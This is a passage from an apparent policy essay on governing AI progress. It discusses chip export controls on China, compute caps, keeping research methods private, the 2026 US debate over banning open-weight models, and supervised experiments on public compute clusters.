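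It is too early to know how well the rule works, because data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. If rented foreign chips make up half of a company's compute, losing them would add just over three months to its lag. The company could turn to smuggled or Chinese-made chips instead.

Earlier controls didn't stop Chinese companies from training strong models. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, describes China as "constrained to some extent" by the controls and organised around open development and rapid deployment. The controls may have encouraged this openness, since companies that share their results need fewer chips for research.

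These controls also affect open developers outside China. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a policy that slows Moonshot delays the next model available to American start-ups and universities. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer belongs to an American company, so a university in São Paulo that wants its own cluster now faces another delay.

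### Would a cap on compute stop new methods?

Some advocates of slower development would limit everyone's compute. Barnett describes two kinds of cap. A FLOP cap limits how many operations a developer can perform in a period, for example 1e21 a month, and governments could enforce it through cloud companies or counters built into chips. A hardware cap limits how many chips a developer can use, and would require a register of chips and a way to verify their location.

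Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, because about half of the innovations would have survived even very strict ones. Researchers would also adapt their experiments, so some of the other half might have survived too. By the same reasoning, export controls are unlikely to stop rival countries from finding new methods. China's DeepSeek, for example, introduced both GRPO and multi-head latent attention under such controls.

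But Barnett counts methods without measuring how much each one contributes. Forethought estimates that developers whose training runs did not grow missed most of the gain in efficiency since 2017. A cap on training run size could therefore remove most of that gain even if researchers still found most of the methods, though Forethought's estimate depends on a long extrapolation.

A cap would also make it harder to confirm that methods work at scale, which Barnett's count largely leaves out. Moonshot could have run its first tests of Muon on eight H100s, but it had to train a much larger model to discover and fix the runaway attention scores. If a cap applied to everyone, nobody would train models large enough to need that fix. If it applied only to some developers, those developers could read about the fix once someone else published it.

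Caps would probably slow recent kinds of research more than the total suggests. Five of the eight innovations from 2024 took more than 1e23 FLOP, so under a cap of 1e21 FLOP a month, each would have taken over eight years. The export rule's limit of 760 H100s is far looser, but if Barnett's trend continues, the median innovation will exceed it by 2028.

Barnett's conclusion therefore holds for the discovery of methods, at least older ones that took less compute to discover. But caps could still substantially affect capability. Barnett thinks governments would have to combine caps with other measures, such as laws on AI development, to control algorithmic progress.

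### Keeping methods private

Cottier also proposed limiting the spread of methods. Staff at the leading labs would hold private talks about the risks of publishing important insights. Cottier estimated a 20 per cent chance (90 per cent range 1 to 50 per cent) that these talks would lead the labs to publish one fewer insight a year of the same importance as Chinchilla scaling. Developers would also invest more in security and stop releasing large new datasets. Instead, dataset owners could offer structured access, which lets others train on the data without receiving a copy.

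The labs have since become far more secretive without any such agreement, mainly for commercial reasons. This secrecy appears to have had a modest effect on the lag, judging by the measure above and by how quickly DeepSeek matched o1. Cottier likewise thought compute deserved more attention than methods or data.

Fully open groups would lose the most from Cottier's proposals. Cottier ranks algorithmic insights as the most harmful thing to publish, followed by training data, models, tools and code. Ai2 and Marin publish all five so that other researchers can check and repeat their work.

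### The 2026 debate over open weights

Limits on open weights target the last step in a capability's spread, its release to anyone who can download a file. Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 on 16 July made the issue urgent in Washington, where senior officials considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting. The article also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals.

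Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta organised the opposition and signed a letter, published by Microsoft (2026), arguing that the country's leadership depends more on an open ecosystem that reaches every sector than on any single frontier model. Nearly 200 start-ups wrote separately that they relied on Chinese open models because they couldn't afford frontier ones, according to CEPA's *AI Confusion*. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, described the leading closed labs as already a duopoly in model revenue.

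OpenAI eventually signed the letter, and Anthropic did not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that a ban would do little to stop criminals because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he instead wanted tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The chip controls and the action against distillation would also protect Anthropic from competitors.

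The administration backed off. Its AI framework sets up voluntary government reviews of closed models before release and states that nothing in it restricts open models once they are out (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). By mid-October, the administration had not put the Chinese open-weight companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, 2026). The rule on rented chips came a month later.

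An earlier attempt to restrict closed models shows how awkward such controls can be. On 12 June the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The next day Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders, according to Lawfare. Z.ai must have prepared the model long before the order, but the order gave customers a reason to want a model that nobody could switch off.

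Restricting published weights is harder still. People around the world copy them within minutes, so a national ban would mainly affect companies and researchers who obey it. Running a model is also much cheaper than developing one. Cottier estimated that the compute for the largest plausible use of a model like GPT-3 would cost about a fifth as much as developing it. Controls therefore have more effect before release.

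Several proposals therefore focus on the decision to release. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) would allow any model, open or closed, into the American market if it passed tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Tech Policy Press's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that such reviews need a ban on models that fail, which raises the problem of enforcement again. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiered release, which falls between publishing a model's weights and withholding them. Such a rule could leave most open models alone and stop the few dangerous ones, if the tests are good enough to tell them apart.

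China could restrict open weights before the United States does. In July, Uren reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that China was considering export restrictions on its AI technology, including open-weight models. Draft export controls followed in the autumn, and the think tank CNAS saw them as a possible shift away from open weights. If Chinese companies stopped publishing model weights, open developers would have to rely on models like Amazon's Ergo. Based on Raschka's figures for early December, the lag would rise from about three months to six.

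### Supervised experiments on large clusters

Both sides could support letting outside researchers run experiments on a large cluster under supervision. A team would submit its code and plan, and the operator would check them, run the job and return the results. Konwinski wants independent scientists to reach the frontier without joining a private lab. Cottier supports structured access to advanced AI systems where there is a strong research or commercial case for it, and the same arrangement could work for the computers that train them.

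Such experiments can be inexpensive by the standards of public research. For example, the missing large-scale comparison of Muon and AdamW would take two runs of about 1e24 FLOP each. Together they would cost about $3 million at $2 per chip-hour, and Alps could finish both in six days. A university can't easily get that many chips at once, but a national programme could reserve a machine for a week.

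The sides would still disagree about what to publish. Open developers most need results that show how to train large models more cheaply, and Cottier would most like to keep those results private. The sides would agree more easily on safety experiments, such as testing whether a way of monitoring small models still works on large ones. The operator and each team could decide before a run whether the results will be public.

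It also matters who operates the cluster. Anthropic and OpenAI have already sought control over what outside evaluators publish about their systems, and a lab that hosted experiments would have the same commercial reasons to do so. A public supercomputing centre would not have those reasons, because it has no model to sell. If it kept records of the large runs on its machines, regulators could also see who was training what, information that any cap on compute would require.
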